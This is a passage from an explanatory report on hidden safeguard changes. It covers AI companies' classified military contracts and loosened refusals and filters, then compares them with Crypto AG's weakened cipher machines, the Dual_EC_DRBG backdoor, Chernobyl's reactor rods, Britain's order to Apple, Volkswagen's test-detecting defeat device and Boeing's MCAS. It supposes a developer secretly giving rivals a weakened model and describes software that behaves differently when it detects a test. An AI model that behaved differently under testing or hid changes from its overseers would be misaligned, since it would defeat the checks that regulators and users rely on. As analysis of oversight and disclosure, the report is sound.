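OpenAI could keep that promise even if it trained the model to refuse very few requests, as long as it kept some safety training and ran the model behind classifiers. It also wrote that it would not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance, which leaves it to decide which safeguards are key. OpenAI did not say in the post whether the Pentagon's version refuses fewer requests than ChatGPT does.

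The published clauses let outsiders compare OpenAI's promises with the contract. In its post, OpenAI rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause is weaker, because it bars a system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. OpenAI's better argument is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, and its agreement covers only the cloud.

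The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much constrained monitoring the Pentagon could do. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on March 2 that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the services. The new text covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that an analyst collects by accident. It is still clearly tighter than the original, and critics could hardly have asked for the change if they had never seen the clause.

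OpenAI and the government disclosed several things the Pentagon must not do with the models but redacted the oversight section, which may explain how violations would be detected. OpenAI says it can verify compliance independently by running and updating its own classifiers, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

Other military work was officially public but hard to access. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract to train staff of Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, to use AI. Viewing the entry in the government's procurement database required logging in to an account. The contract was active when OpenAI announced that its agreement excluded the NSA. The contract did not make the announcement false, because Cyber Command is a separate organisation. But the two have long shared a director, so someone who read only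 the announcement could have underestimated how close OpenAI's work was to the intelligence agencies.

### Google's classified agreement and the staff protests

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agreement required Google to help adjust its safety settings when the government asked. Google said the deal involved no custom work.

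Both statements could be accurate. Google already lets developers using its Gemini API loosen or switch off some content filters. If the Pentagon asked Google to adjust the same filters, Google could do so without building anything new. The government might also never have asked. The statements would conflict if Google retrained a model to refuse less or created a filter setting that no other customer could get. Google has not published the clause, so the public cannot check which of these changes it covers.

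How a safeguard is changed affects how the change might be exposed. Several people would normally work on retraining a model, and they would leave test results and files behind, whereas one engineer could change a filter threshold in minutes. A general duty to adjust settings on request also means that the safeguards could change many times under the same contract. Even a journalist who obtained the whole agreement would not know which configuration was running.

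In 2026, Google staff objected to the military work in a letter to the company's leadership, and an employee resigned, but the protest did not stop the agreement. In 2018, after thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025.

In March, a group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They did so despite having a direct commercial interest in Anthropic losing the Pentagon's business. Their brief suggests that AI companies employ many people who object strongly to military uses, which adds to the risk of a leak. So far, though, the objectors have argued about terms and principles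 that were already in the news, and none is publicly known to have revealed how a model on a classified network behaves.

### Should these configurations be secret?

The Pentagon has a good security reason to hide some details. An enemy that knew which topics a military model would discuss and which filters were used with it could learn what analysts use the model for, or plant text in documents to make the model refuse to process them. A list of the topics on which the model no longer refuses would be especially useful.

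This reason does not apply to everything the Pentagon has withheld. Anthropic's lawsuit made public that Claude Gov's monitoring cannot intervene and that the Pentagon's policy allowed offensive cyber operations. OpenAI published its limits on surveillance and weapons within a day of signing. The government is not publicly known to have claimed that either disclosure damaged an operation. It is hard to see why disclosing that a military model refuses fewer requests would do more harm, particularly since Anthropic had already said this about Claude Gov.

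Officials and their supporters also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use lawful weapons and tools. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning a mission does need to know whether the software will work. Khlaaf, a critic of the contracts, partly agrees. She worries that private companies make decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility.

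This argument is about who should choose the safeguards. It does not show that the choice should be secret, and if anything it supports disclosure, because voters and legislators can hold a government responsible for lowering a model's refusal rate only if they know it did so. When a company sets the limits, the public can at least read its policy. If the limits are whatever the law allows, people need to know how the government interprets the law, and agencies often classify those interpretations too.

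Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argues that the public deserves to know how the Pentagon uses AI and "under what constraints". A government could meet much of this demand without helping an enemy. It could disclose that a military version of an AI system exists, which kinds of safeguards differ from those in the public version, who approved the differences and who checks the results, while keeping the prompts, thresholds and topic lists classified.

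### What has leaked and what has not

The lawsuits, leaks and announcements have revealed much about terms and intentions. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to permit every lawful use, and at some point it wanted a model from OpenAI that rarely refused. Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes", with some limits.

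None of this shows how the deployed models behave. A model supplied under a permissive contract may still refuse many requests because its developer never retrained it, and one supplied under a strict contract may be willing to help with anything, leaving only the customer's promises to limit its use. Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less, but no published measurement shows how much less.

The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The Intercept could not put the same question to the Pentagon's version, so it could not compare the two.

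Someone with authorised access, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or cleared congressional staff, could run the refusal test described earlier on both versions and publish the two refusal rates while keeping the questions secret. No such figures are publicly known for any of the four companies' models.

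## Classified alterations in encryption and nuclear reactors

Encryption and nuclear power, unlike AI chatbots, have existed long enough to show whether a government and its supplier can hide a technical change for decades. The owners of one cipher-machine company hid their changes to its products for about 50 years, while a secret British order to Apple reached the newspapers within weeks.

### Crypto AG's weak machines

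Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, made machines that governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies and armed forces. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring explain in *Operation Rubicon* that the buyers worked through intermediaries so that only a few people knew who owned it. Crypto AG sold its machines to more than sixty countries.

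Crypto AG made two grades of encryption machine. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, investigated the company in 2020. According to the delegation's report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an intelligence agency could break the encryption of the "weak" machines with realistic effort, but not that of the "strong" ones.

A cipher machine of this type combines a message with a long stream of characters that looks random. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produces the same stream and removes it. If the designers secretly make the stream less varied than it appears, the machines still work and the text still looks scrambled, so a customer who sends test messages and checks that they arrive correctly will notice nothing. Suppose a machine seems to offer a billion billion different streams, but a hidden rule limits it to a billion. An agency that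 knows the rule can try them all on a computer.

The agencies used the machines to follow Egypt's negotiating strategy at the Camp David peace talks in 1978 and to read more than 19,000 messages during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States also passed intercepted Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War in 1982.

The first serious warning came in 1977, when Crypto AG's chief executive fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Frutiger had apparently repaired the Syrian machines without permission, according to *The intelligence coup of the century*, a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by The News International. The CIA was furious that the company had fired him instead of keeping him on the payroll so that he would stay quiet.

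Also in 1977, the company's former head of research and development, presumably Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for foreign customers. The army's signals office advised the police to obtain a suspect machine abroad and take it apart, but it took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. The office found that the machine's circuits did not match the user manual, but concluded in 1983 that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

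In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release. After the company dismissed him in 1993, journalists took up his story, and the Swiss police investigated again. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any tampering, and the rest had just heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership to a foundation in Liechtenstein, but closed the inquiry in 1995 without learning who was behind the foundation.

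Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned in autumn 1993 that the CIA and BND owned the firm, but it told the police that it had no sign of this. Its chief and one or two colleagues kept the secret from successive defence ministers, and the service used what it knew to read foreign messages itself. GPDel concluded that the service had no right to put its own intelligence gathering ahead of a criminal inquiry, and that this choice belonged to elected politicians.

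The agencies' own records exposed them. Some time after 2000, American intelligence staff wrote a history of the operation with German help, and the BND later received a copy. Journalists obtained that copy, and Miller (2020) published the story as *The intelligence coup of the century* in the *Washington Post* in February 2020, alongside German and Swiss broadcasters. The operation had already ended by then. The BND had left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA had sold the company's assets in 2018, as The Daily Beast reported.

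The consequences fell mostly on people who had not run the operation, and no CIA or BND officer is publicly known to have been punished. The Swiss economics ministry suspended the successor companies' general export licences in December 2019, as journalists were preparing their stories, and one of its offices filed a criminal complaint in February 2020. GPDel found that the suspension had no legal justification and that the complaint was politically motivated. Swiss experts disagreed about whether the operation had violated the country's neutrality. Swissinfo quoted a lawyer who saw a clear violation and a political scientist who thought the question mattered only if the authorities had known of the operation.

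GPDel believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to Switzerland. Because the company made its machines there, the Swiss authorities could inspect the ones they bought and sometimes influence their design, a protection few foreign customers had.

### A random-number generator with a possible hidden key

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can guess, for example to create the key for a secure web connection. A computer usually calculates them from an internal state, a secret number that changes with each use. Anyone who learns the state can predict all the numbers that follow.

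In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards bind federal agencies and guide companies around the world, published four approved methods. The NSA had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way to multiply points on such a curve by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the multiplier. The generator takes three steps each time:

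1. It multiplies P by its secret state and turns the result into a number, r.
2. It multiplies Q by r and outputs most of the result.
3. It multiplies P by r and turns the result into its next state.

Some number e connects the two points, so that P = e × Q. Suppose that an eavesdropper knows e and sees the output, r × Q. Multiplying it by e gives:

e × (r × Q) = r × (e × Q) = r × P

The eavesdropper now has the next state and can predict everything the generator will produce. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by researchers who studied the generator, puts the amount of output needed at 32 bytes.

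Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they noted that the standard did not explain how Q was derived. Someone who had chosen e first and calculated one point from the other could predict the output of every product that used those points, while someone who had picked the points at random could not. Outsiders could not tell from the points which had happened. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". This overstated the evidence, which showed only that somebody might have the key.

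Others had seen the problem earlier. According to Project Bullrun, patent filings by Certicom, a Canadian encryption company, show that both Certicom and the NSA knew of the weakness by 2005. One application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard. Anyone could have read about the back door there for the next year, but hardly anyone did.

Many cryptographers thought the 2007 warning had little practical importance because they doubted that anyone would choose a generator about a thousand times slower than the alternatives. But in 2004, as Niederhagen recounts in *Dual EC*, the security company RSA had made that generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, the default in BSAFE, its toolkit for software developers. Developers who used BSAFE got Dual_EC_DRBG unless they changed the setting.

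In September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica used documents from Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had tried to weaken encryption standards, and the *Times* connected this effort to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST then advised against using the generator, and RSA told its customers to stop using it. Route Fifty expected NIST's advice to surprise few cryptographers (*Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013). That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year, to make the generator its default. RSA denied ever making a contract intended to weaken its products. NIST withdrew the generator from its recommendations in 2014.

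Nobody has published the number e, and the NSA has never publicly admitted to having it. The documents and the payment make deliberate weakening much more likely than a mistake. In 2015 the NSA's former director of research, Michael Wertheimer, called it "regrettable" that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007, but he did not say it contained a back door.

The affair damaged NIST because private companies and foreign governments adopt its encryption standards by choice, because they trust them, and the agency had published a weakened one. NIST reopened the standard for public comment, and in 2014 a panel of outside experts advised it to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA. The NSA also lost trust. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two new NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, after experts from several American allies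 objected, some of them citing Dual_EC_DRBG. The experts who objected had no proof that anything was wrong with the new methods.

### How intruders reused the weakness at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and government agencies relied on to protect their connections. Juniper had replaced NIST's Q with its own, and it said that it also passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden that output from eavesdroppers. But a programming error made the firewall skip the second generator.

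In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with one of their own. If they had calculated their Q from a secret number, as seems likely, they could decrypt traffic through the affected firewalls. The firewalls kept working normally. Juniper found and announced the change in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's investigation had linked the change to hackers working for the Chinese government.

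The Juniper case shows how a secret weakness can help someone other than its creator. Whoever designed Dual_EC_DRBG may have expected that only the holder of e could exploit it, but the intruders could do so by changing just one constant. Secrecy was only part of the cause, since the warning had been public for five years. But if the NSA had acknowledged the problem in 2007, or NIST had withdrawn the generator then, Juniper would have had a much better reason to remove it before 2012.

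### The RBMK reactor's shutdown rods

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design. A reactor's power depends on how many neutrons go on to split more atoms, so operators reduce power by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Each RBMK rod had a length of graphite hanging below it. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started to fall, the graphite displaced that water, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, power at the bottom of the core could briefly rise.

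The effect was dangerous only when operators had raised most of the rods and the power was unevenly spread. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully, so a surge at the start of insertion could do damage before the rods stopped it.

Soviet engineers saw this effect in late 1983, during startup tests of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. The project's scientific manager warned that triggering the emergency system could increase the reaction in some conditions. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect. He said that design changes would follow and that he would limit how many rods operators could fully raise, but neither happened. Many of the specialists apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

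Information about the defect did reach the plants, so it is too simple to say that the designers hid it. But the information did not become part of the operating rules, and INSAG-7 concluded that the operators on duty in 1986 did not understand the danger.

Officials did conceal the cause of an earlier accident, in 1975, when an RBMK reactor near Leningrad suffered fuel damage and released radioactive material. They blamed a manufacturing defect. A Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted found this unconvincing, because specialists who reviewed the accident in 1976 had recommended work on the reactor's design and a faster shutdown system. The people in charge of the other plants never learned the real causes.

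After the Leningrad accident, the authorities required operators to shut the reactor down if the reactivity margin, a measure of how much absorption the inserted rods provided, fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed. They did not know that a low margin could also make the emergency shutdown dangerous. The margin was hard to check because the instrument was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. An operator who thinks a rule only makes the reactor easier to control may reasonably be more willing to break it than one who knows that doing so could cause an explosion.

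On the night of April 26, 1986, the operators ran a test with nearly all the rods raised. When they triggered the emergency shutdown, the power surged and the reactor exploded. INSAG-7 calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", although other faults could have started a similar accident.

### Two accounts of the Chernobyl accident

At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the accident mainly on an unlikely series of operator violations and did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and relied on it in their first report. Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the explosion with the Soviet figures and suggested that the rods might have added to the surge. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another meeting in Vienna in 1987, and the IAEA published its revised assessment in 1992.

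| Question | Soviet account, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Could operators run the reactor for long below 700 megawatts? | Safety procedures forbade it | No such ban existed, though one should have |
| Did they break the rules by disabling the emergency cooling? | Yes | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did |
| Would the automatic turbine shutdown, which they had blocked, have saved the reactor? | Yes | It might have destroyed the reactor earlier |
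| Did the shutdown rods contribute? | Not mentioned | Probably decisively |

INSAG-7 still criticised the operators for going ahead at 200 megawatts when the test plan called for at least 700, and for changing the plan on the spot. Dyatlov, who supervised the test, rejected many of these criticisms. He had an interest in defending himself, but he was right that operators could not take account of a danger nobody had explained to them.

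Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 more plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov and two of the plant's managers to ten years in prison, five years before the IAEA corrected its account. The correction also came too late for many foreign specialists, including those at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had finished its analysis by 1987. Operator error remained a common explanation of the accident long afterwards.

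After the accident, Soviet engineers improved the rods, added a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds, and put extra absorbers in the core. The Soviet commission found that engineers had proposed solutions to all the known faults in the shutdown system before 1986. The state did not act on these proposals. It might not have paid for the changes even if the faults had been public, but operators who knew the reason for the 15-rod rule could have protected themselves at almost no cost.

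### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice, which requires a company to remain able to give the authorities data when they have a warrant. The company is generally not allowed to confirm receiving one (IBTimes UK, *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*).

The order affected Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds a key to customers' backups, photos and certain other data. When a customer switches the feature on, only the customer holds the key, so Apple cannot read the data or hand over readable copies.

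The *Washington Post* reported the order on February 7. Its sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant to the US government, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). *The Times* of London then wrote that Home Office sources had confirmed the report.

Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users later that month. Reason's *Apple Takes U.K. to Court Over Demand To Weaken Encryption* (2025) quotes Apple's announcement that it could "no longer offer" the feature. Apple did not mention any government order. Existing users would have to switch the feature off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, because Apple could not do it for them. British customers therefore knew which safeguard they were losing, although Apple could not tell them why. If Apple had secretly built a way into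 the encrypted backups instead, customers would have believed the safeguard was still in place.

Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office asked the judges to keep even the "bare details" of the case secret, meaning its existence, its subject and the parties' names. It also asked them to leave the hearing off the public list, which the judges called a "truly extraordinary step". They held the hearing in private so that the government could make its argument, and rejected that argument on April 7, 2025, without saying whether the order existed.

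The government has a good reason for its policy of neither confirming nor denying such orders. If officials denied false reports but refused to comment on true ones, suspects could learn from each refusal which services the police could read, so officials have to give the same answer every time. But by 2025, anyone who wanted to avoid British surveillance could read about the order in the newspapers.

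The secrecy also made it hard to tell how far the order went. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had backed down. Days later the tribunal issued a decision based on "assumed facts", which let it discuss the order without confirming that it existed. On those facts the order covered iCloud users worldwide and more data than Advanced Data Protection did, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. American users could not tell from the two statements whether their data was still at risk. Britain did drop the broad demand but then issued another that covered only British users, and Apple challenged that too, as Singh reported in August 2026 in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*.

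On November 19, 2026, the tribunal ruled that the Home Office could no longer refuse to confirm that the notice existed. Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about it. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to two newspapers, so the government had already departed from its policy. The contents of the notice remain secret. It is still in force, and new British users still cannot turn the feature on, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. The main hearing should take place in 2027.

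### Why one secret lasted decades and another weeks

| Case | Start | First known warning | Strong public evidence | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1970, under secret ownership | 1977 | February 2020 | November 2020, from the Swiss inquiry |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2004 to 2006 | 2005 in private, 2007 in public | September 2013 | None from the NSA |
| RBMK rods | Tests showed the defect in 1983 | 1983 | 1987 | 1987, from Soviet experts |
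| UK order to Apple | January 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | November 2026 |

How long a secret lasted depends on what counts as exposure. Public evidence that Dual_EC_DRBG could have a hidden key appeared within about a year of the standard's publication, but evidence that the NSA had deliberately weakened it emerged six years later. Crypto AG's secret lasted another 43 years after the company's former research chief went to the police. In both cases, people could notice the weakness but could not prove who had caused it.

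It mattered a great deal whether the people who knew wanted secrecy. Almost every organisation that learned the truth about Crypto AG gained from staying quiet. The CIA and BND could read other countries' messages, the managers had a profitable company, and the Swiss service got intelligence of its own. This is close to what Pozen calls a deep secret, which a small group of like-minded officials keeps from outsiders who do not know what to ask. Apple, by contrast, opposed the order it received. The American government also had a strong reason to object, since Britain was demanding access to Americans' data.

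Secrecy also depended on whether users could notice the change. A weak cipher machine could encrypt and decrypt messages just as a strong one did, so ordinary use did not reveal the weakness. Apple's change removed a setting from British phones, and users would have asked about that even without the leak.

Secrecy did its own harm when it kept information from people who needed it to make decisions. The RBMK operators needed to know why the 15-rod rule existed, and Juniper's engineers needed to know that the risk in their generator was more than theoretical. Bühler sold machines in Iran without knowing that his employer belonged to the CIA, so he could not judge how dangerous the trips were. In Apple's case, most of the harm to users came from the order itself. The secrecy mainly kept Apple from explaining its decision and made it harder for legislators to debate the order.

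### Where the comparison with AI holds

Crypto AG sold strong encryption machines to some customers and secretly weakened ones that looked normal to others. An AI developer that secretly gave suspected competitors a weaker configuration of its model would be doing much the same. The competitors would struggle to detect the difference because, like Crypto AG's customers, they would have no strong version to compare with their own.

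A model with looser safeguards for a defence agency is different, because the agency asked for the change and is not its victim. The danger is closer to that of the RBMK reactor. Suppose the developer's tests show that the altered model gives reckless answers when a request is long and includes several documents. The developer tells the agency's procurement office, which classifies the finding and tells analysts only to keep their requests short. An analyst in a hurry may assume the rule is just for convenience and break it. The agency could prevent this by telling the analysts the reason for the rule, even if it kept the finding from everyone else.

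The comparison is weakest in the number of people who can examine the product. The Swiss took about three years to obtain one suspect cipher machine. Only about 15 RBMK reactors were running in 1986, all in the Soviet Union, where the government controlled what engineers could publish. Millions of people can question a public chatbot, so a secret change to it has far more chances to be discovered than a weakness in a cipher machine did.

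Anyone could read the complete design of Dual_EC_DRBG, which let two researchers show mathematically how a hidden key would work. Chatbot users can see only the answers, not the model's weights, so they may notice that the answers have become worse without learning how or why.

An AI model on a classified network is much closer to Crypto AG's situation, since few people can use it and nearly all of them have promised to keep secrets. The secret also would not need to be kept as long, because an AI model rarely stays in service for many years, as a cipher machine could. But contracts, test results and messages about an old model may survive after it is retired, as the CIA's history of the Crypto AG operation did after the operation ended. By the time journalists obtained that history, the CIA had sold Crypto AG's assets, and the successor companies lost their export licences. An AI developer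 would probably still be in business under the same name, selling newer models to customers who had trusted the old one.

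## Changes hidden from regulators in cars and aircraft

Volkswagen and Boeing each hid part of a product's software from a regulator that was deciding whether to approve it. Neither company had a military or intelligence secret to protect. Volkswagen sold its cars for about seven years before admitting what it had done. The officials who set pilot training for Boeing's aircraft learned the full extent of what a flight-control system could do only after a crash killed 189 people.

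### Software that recognised the test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. The carmaker submits test results and a description of the emission controls, including anything that changes how they work in use. The tests follow published driving patterns on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still.

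In 2006, Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for American buyers realised that it could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can worsen asthma, and still attract enough customers. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department that they wrote software that detected emissions tests, so that the emission controls worked fully during a test and much less well on the road. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law.

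Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger engine. Outside tests, its cars used less of the fluid that removes NOx, so the tank could be smaller and leave more room in the boot.

Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. In November, a supervisor heard their objections, decided to continue, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were damaging their exhaust systems by staying in test mode on the road. They used a document to explain this to two senior supervisors, who each told them to destroy it. The company then made the software better at recognising a test and installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance. It told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

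The EPA had already sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in 1973, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* (2015), and the company paid a $120,000 fine. That small penalty, imposed more than 30 years earlier, evidently did not deter the engineers' supervisors.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and in the hills. CARB also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported the following NOx emissions:

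| Car | Laboratory test | Road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the hills |

Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 g/km, about 16 times what it had emitted in the laboratory.

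The engineers had ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. They measured the road emissions with warm engines, because a cold engine emits more NOx. When they ran the portable instruments alongside CARB's laboratory equipment on car B, the two NOx totals agreed to within about 10%.

The measurements could not show why the cars behaved this way. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. But cars A and B were both Volkswagens, and CARB could now ask the company to explain their results.

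### From measurement to admission

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. Oliver Schmidt, who dealt with American regulators for the company, wrote to a colleague that they should first decide whether to be honest, according to the criminal complaint quoted by Automotive Fleet. Supervisors chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. Over the next 18 months, employees offered CARB repairs that did not address the real cause, and blamed driving patterns and technical problems.

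CARB kept testing and asked increasingly detailed questions. Regulators then threatened to withhold certification for Volkswagen's 2016 models, without which the company could not sell them. Supervisors still approved a script that would have continued the deception at a meeting on August 19, 2015. At that meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. A supervisor formally admitted to the defeat device on September 3. The EPA and CARB announced the violation on September 18. In CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the agencies credited the university and the ICCT with raising the first questions.

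This sequence fits poorly with Grimes's assumption that an insider is equally likely to reveal a secret in any year. Employees had raised objections inside Volkswagen since 2006, but the first known disclosure to an American regulator came when CARB already had the measurements and was threatening the company's sales. Outside testing probably made it much easier for an insider to talk, because the employee was explaining a result that CARB already had.

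The threat to withhold certification did not work by itself. In January 2015, CARB refused to approve Audi's larger 2016 diesels until the company confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely gave that assurance on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. After the September admission, CARB added a test for defeat devices. CARB (2015) told the company in a letter of November 2 that it had used the test on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with the larger engine. The EPA accused Volkswagen of a second violation the same day. Volkswagen denied it, but Audi admitted on November 19 that the cars had undisclosed software, including one function that met the legal definition of a defeat device.

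### The bill for Volkswagen

The first American notice covered about 482,000 cars. Cars with larger engines brought the total to about 590,000, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The Congressional Research Service noted that the company reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and deceive customers, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing cars with false statements about their emissions. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accepted an outside monitor for three years. An earlier settlement, worth up to $14.7 billion, had provided money to buy back or repair the cars with smaller engines, compensate owners and reduce pollution. That was about $30,000 per car, probably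 more than many of the cars had cost new. Volkswagen has put its total costs at more than €30 billion. The scandal also hurt other carmakers.

### What Boeing's MCAS did

Airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose higher at steep angles. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this, so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

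In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high load on the aircraft. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights had shown handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, removed the load condition and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could act again after the pilots had counteracted it.

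Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. According to a later investigation by the House transportation committee, Boeing employees authorised to act for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the session but did not report it to the agency.

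### Who at the FAA knew

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need before they move to a new model. Boeing wanted the group to require only a computer course for the 737 MAX. Simulator training would have made the plane more expensive for airlines, and Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it.

According to notes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

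In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. That November, Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS was now active at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither corrected what Forkner had told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. In 2017 the group approved a computer course for pilots, and its report did not mention MCAS. Most pilots therefore had no way to know that the system existed.

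According to Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company had told the FAA staff who assessed whether the aircraft was safe to fly that MCAS could act in a wider range of conditions. An international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's effects hard to recognise. The criminal case concerned Boeing's disclosures to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the only office it needed to mislead, because that group's decision depended on the missing information.

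### Two crashes and a grounding

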